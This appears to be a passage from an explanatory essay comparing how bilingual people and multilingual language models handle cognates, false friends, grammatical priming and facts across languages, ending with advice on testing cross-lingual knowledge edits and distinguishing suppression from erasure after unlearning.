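Bilingual readers usually read cognates faster than comparable words. They read false friends, such as "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch, either more slowly or at the ordinary speed. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, tested small Dutch-English models on sentences from two such reading studies. In place of reading time they used surprisal:

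surprisal = −log₂ *p*(word | preceding text)

The higher the probability a model gives a word, the lower the word's surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Four models were trained on the same text, three-quarters of it Dutch, and differed only in which words with the same spelling had a single embedding for both languages.

| Words with a shared embedding | Cognates | False friends |
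|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | Easier | Easier |
| Only cognates | Easier | No clear difference |
| Only false friends | No clear difference | Easier |
| Neither kind | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| *Human readers* | *Easier* | *Harder, or no difference* |

A word was easier to predict when its Dutch and English forms shared an embedding, whether or not it meant the same thing in both languages. This seems to be mainly an effect of frequency, because a shared embedding is trained on both Dutch and English text. The only model that matched people shared embeddings just for cognates, which the researchers had picked out for it in advance.

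Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, found a similar reliance on spelling in larger models. They asked the models whether two words from different languages meant the same thing. LLaMA-3.1 answered correctly for 94% of cognates, 72% of translations that look different and 29% of false friends. For false friends with identical spelling, such as "gift", which means "poison" in German, it was right at most 6% of the time.

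But when the models had to choose between two definitions of a word, cognates gave them no consistent advantage. Similar spelling led them to match two words without helping them find what either one meant. The comparison with people is loose, because most of the human experiments measure the speed of readers who already know the words, while these five models chose the right definition only 48 to 65% of the time, and guessing gives 50%.

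### Grammar carries over

Language models have so far matched people most closely in grammar. After a Dutch phrase built like "the crown of the king", a bilingual speaker becomes more likely to say "the hat of the nun" in English instead of "the nun's hat". Salhan, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle*, trained 285 small bilingual models with English as the second language and looked for this kind of priming in the Dutch-English models. They found it clearly in nine of ten conditions and marginally in the other. The priming appeared even when English made up only a tenth of the training text.

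*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that priming also works in both directions, although a dominant first language increased interference only in tests of English. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) links the start of priming to the model's progress in its second language. It also reports that priming may persist after the model has largely forgotten its first language, if the two languages are similar enough.

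That trace of a forgotten language resembles the adoptees' ability to still tell Korean consonants apart. Neither result is evidence about factual knowledge, because a model can carry a grammatical construction from Dutch into English and still have to learn a fact, such as who the king is, separately in each language.

### The language of the question

Marian and Kaushanskaya's questions about lakes and statues would be easy to put to a model. *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025) comes fairly close, but it tests judgements instead of memories. Two models played a monolingual or a bilingual speaker and, in one task, judged how pleasant words are. Llama did 30 to 33 points better with Chinese prompts than with Dutch ones. Qwen did better in Chinese when playing a monolingual speaker, but 42 points better in Dutch when playing a bilingual one. The language of the prompt clearly matters, but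 its effect is not much like a stable cue to memory, since it reversed in Qwen when the role changed.

Tests of single facts are more informative, and models differ from people on them. When a question had only one right answer, the language it was asked in made little difference to the accuracy of Marian and Kaushanskaya's participants. ECLeKTic shows that whether a model gives the right answer often depends on the language of the question.

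### Judging the pairings

| In people | In models | Does the comparison hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | Embeddings | Partly | Spelling and frequency matter in both, but a shared embedding also makes false friends easier |
| Concepts | Middle layers | Yes, for word meanings | Translations overlap in both, with shifts for each language, but this doesn't establish a single record of a fact |
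| Proficiency | Amount of training text | Only loosely | More text in a language brings more facts as well as more skill |
| Language as a recall cue | Language of the prompt | Mostly not | It mainly affects which answer people give, but often whether a model finds the answer |
| Lost access after brain damage | Suppression after unlearning | Only as a warning | A missing answer doesn't prove a missing memory, but the nun lost the use of a language, whereas unlearning targets facts |

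Some evidence fits a comparison between a person's proficiency in a language and the amount of text a model was trained on, but it doesn't show that the two work the same way. Mathewson found that 40 national languages with plenty of training text lay closer to the other languages in NLLB-200 (an average distance of 0.24) than 95 languages with less text did (0.30). The paper likens this to the effect of proficiency in the revised hierarchical model, which describes the routes people take from words to meanings. A distance between vectors can't show whether a word in a small language is linked to its meaning through a larger one, and vectors learned from little text may lie further away simply because they are noisier.

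Reading experiments seem to complicate the relationship further. In *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading* (2026), surprisal from both bilingual and monolingual models explained reading times best for people with intermediate English, and less well for weaker and stronger readers.

Salhan and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed and varied when English appeared and how much of it there was. Models that learned English after another language predicted second-language readers' reading times better than models that learned both together. But better English did not make a model more like a person who had learned English second. With 100 million tokens, the models that learned both languages together had the best English grammar, scoring 61.6% on a test where guessing gives 50%. The best of the other schedules scored 56.3%.

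Brain damage would be a closer comparison to unlearning if there were patients who spoke both languages normally but had lost one particular fact. The French nun's case is almost the reverse, since she had trouble speaking her languages, not remembering a particular fact.

### What people have that models lack

A bilingual child can hear "dog" and "perro" while looking at the same dog. Text rarely provides such a shared object, and Gaber and colleagues' two copies of English had none. Both Škrjanec and colleagues and Tanwar and colleagues mention the lack of perceptual grounding (the connection between words and perceived things) when discussing why models handle look-alike words differently from people. Zhang and colleagues compare a model trained on unpaired text in several languages to a crude fusion of a vision model and a language model, whose two parts share little information internally.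 None of these groups varied the amount of grounding, so its role is conjecture.

Text can also carry a surprising amount of what people perceive. Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 that languages acquire basic colour words in a rough order, with black and white first, then red, and purple, pink and orange near the end. Mathewson found that NLLB-200's colour vectors fall in nearly this order along their main direction of variation, with a correlation of 0.93, although the model was trained only on text. The later colour words are probably also rarer, and the study controlled for frequency only roughly, by using word length.

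Training on pictures doesn't seem to be enough to make models transfer every fact between languages, since Google trains its Gemini models on images as well as text and they still fail to transfer some. To test directly whether pictures help, researchers could train two bilingual models on the same text and pictures, giving one matching captions in both languages and the other the same captions shuffled. They could then teach both models new facts in one language and compare how well the models use them in the other.

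People also often learn a second language through their first. Researchers have tested the order of learning in models, but mainly for its effect on reading and grammar. The model that Oji and colleagues studied learned Persian after English, and most facts still failed to transfer, so this order does not ensure transfer by itself. It is unclear whether the order helps at all, because they had no matching model that learned both languages together. Salhan and colleagues note that their training schedules leave out interaction, feedback, social context and the goals people have when they communicate.

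Deliberate translation is less of a difference between people and models than it used to be, because models that reason before answering can work on a Japanese question in English. Diskind and colleagues measured how much this helps. But if Arjun notices that his Hindi sentence about the pharmacy disagrees with his English one, he can correct it for good. A model that reasons its way to the right answer in Hindi still has the same weights, so it has to reason through the question again for the next user.

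People may transfer knowledge between languages better than models do, but nobody has shown this using a common measure. The evidence on people and models comes from separate studies that used different questions about different facts. A fair comparison would teach bilingual people and models the same invented facts in one language, vary the number of repetitions, and test both with the same questions in the other language.

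### Choosing languages for edits and tests

Verma and colleagues recommend testing an edit in every language in which people use the model, and are particularly concerned about corrections that matter for safety. The results on script suggest that engineers should also write the correction in at least one language for each script that users type, spelling the subject's name as those users would. For Hindi, that includes Latin letters as well as Devanagari. A closely related language in another script is a poor substitute, since ROME edits in Hindi had so little effect in Urdu.

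It also helps to test in languages left out of the edit. Suppose the engineer corrects the Holmen story in English and Hindi. Marathi uses the same script as Hindi, so if the model still repeats the story in Marathi, the edit has probably changed how the model answers questions in English and Hindi without changing everything it stores about the story. The tests should include reworded questions, and questions about true facts that the edit was not meant to change.

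### Which layers to suspect

If a model shows no trace of the new answer in any layer when asked a question in Hindi, the edit probably didn't affect how it processes that question. The first place to look for the cause is the early layers that assemble the name from its tokens. Moving an English-only edit to another layer is unlikely to help. Verma and colleagues measured how much of an English edit reached other languages in Llama-3.1-8B. The share peaked at about 0.4 for German, near layer 12 of 32, but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu.

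If the new answer appears in the middle layers but the model gives a different one, the error is more likely to come from the late layers.

If unlearning changes hidden states only in the late layers, that suggests suppression. Changes in the middle layers, such as those MUTE makes, don't rule out suppression.

### Telling suppression from erasure

A useful recovery test must not give away the missing fact. The easiest test is to ask a question in one language and tell the model to answer in another, which reveals knowledge that it can reach but not express in the language of the question. Engineers can also search the model's hidden states for the old answer. Finding it is good evidence that the knowledge was suppressed, but failing to find it is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone if the model was trained with a method that scrambles those states, such as RMU.

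Relearning is more demanding. The engineer retrains a copy of the model on some of the removed facts and tests it on the others, including in languages not used for retraining. If the others also come back, the weights probably still contained them. The engineer should also retrain a second model in the same way, one that never learned any of these facts, because retraining alone might improve a model's guesses.

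For the Holmen story, the copy would have to relearn one of the false claims and then answer questions about the others. The 21-year prison sentence would be a bad claim to relearn, because a model could guess from it that the crime was murder.
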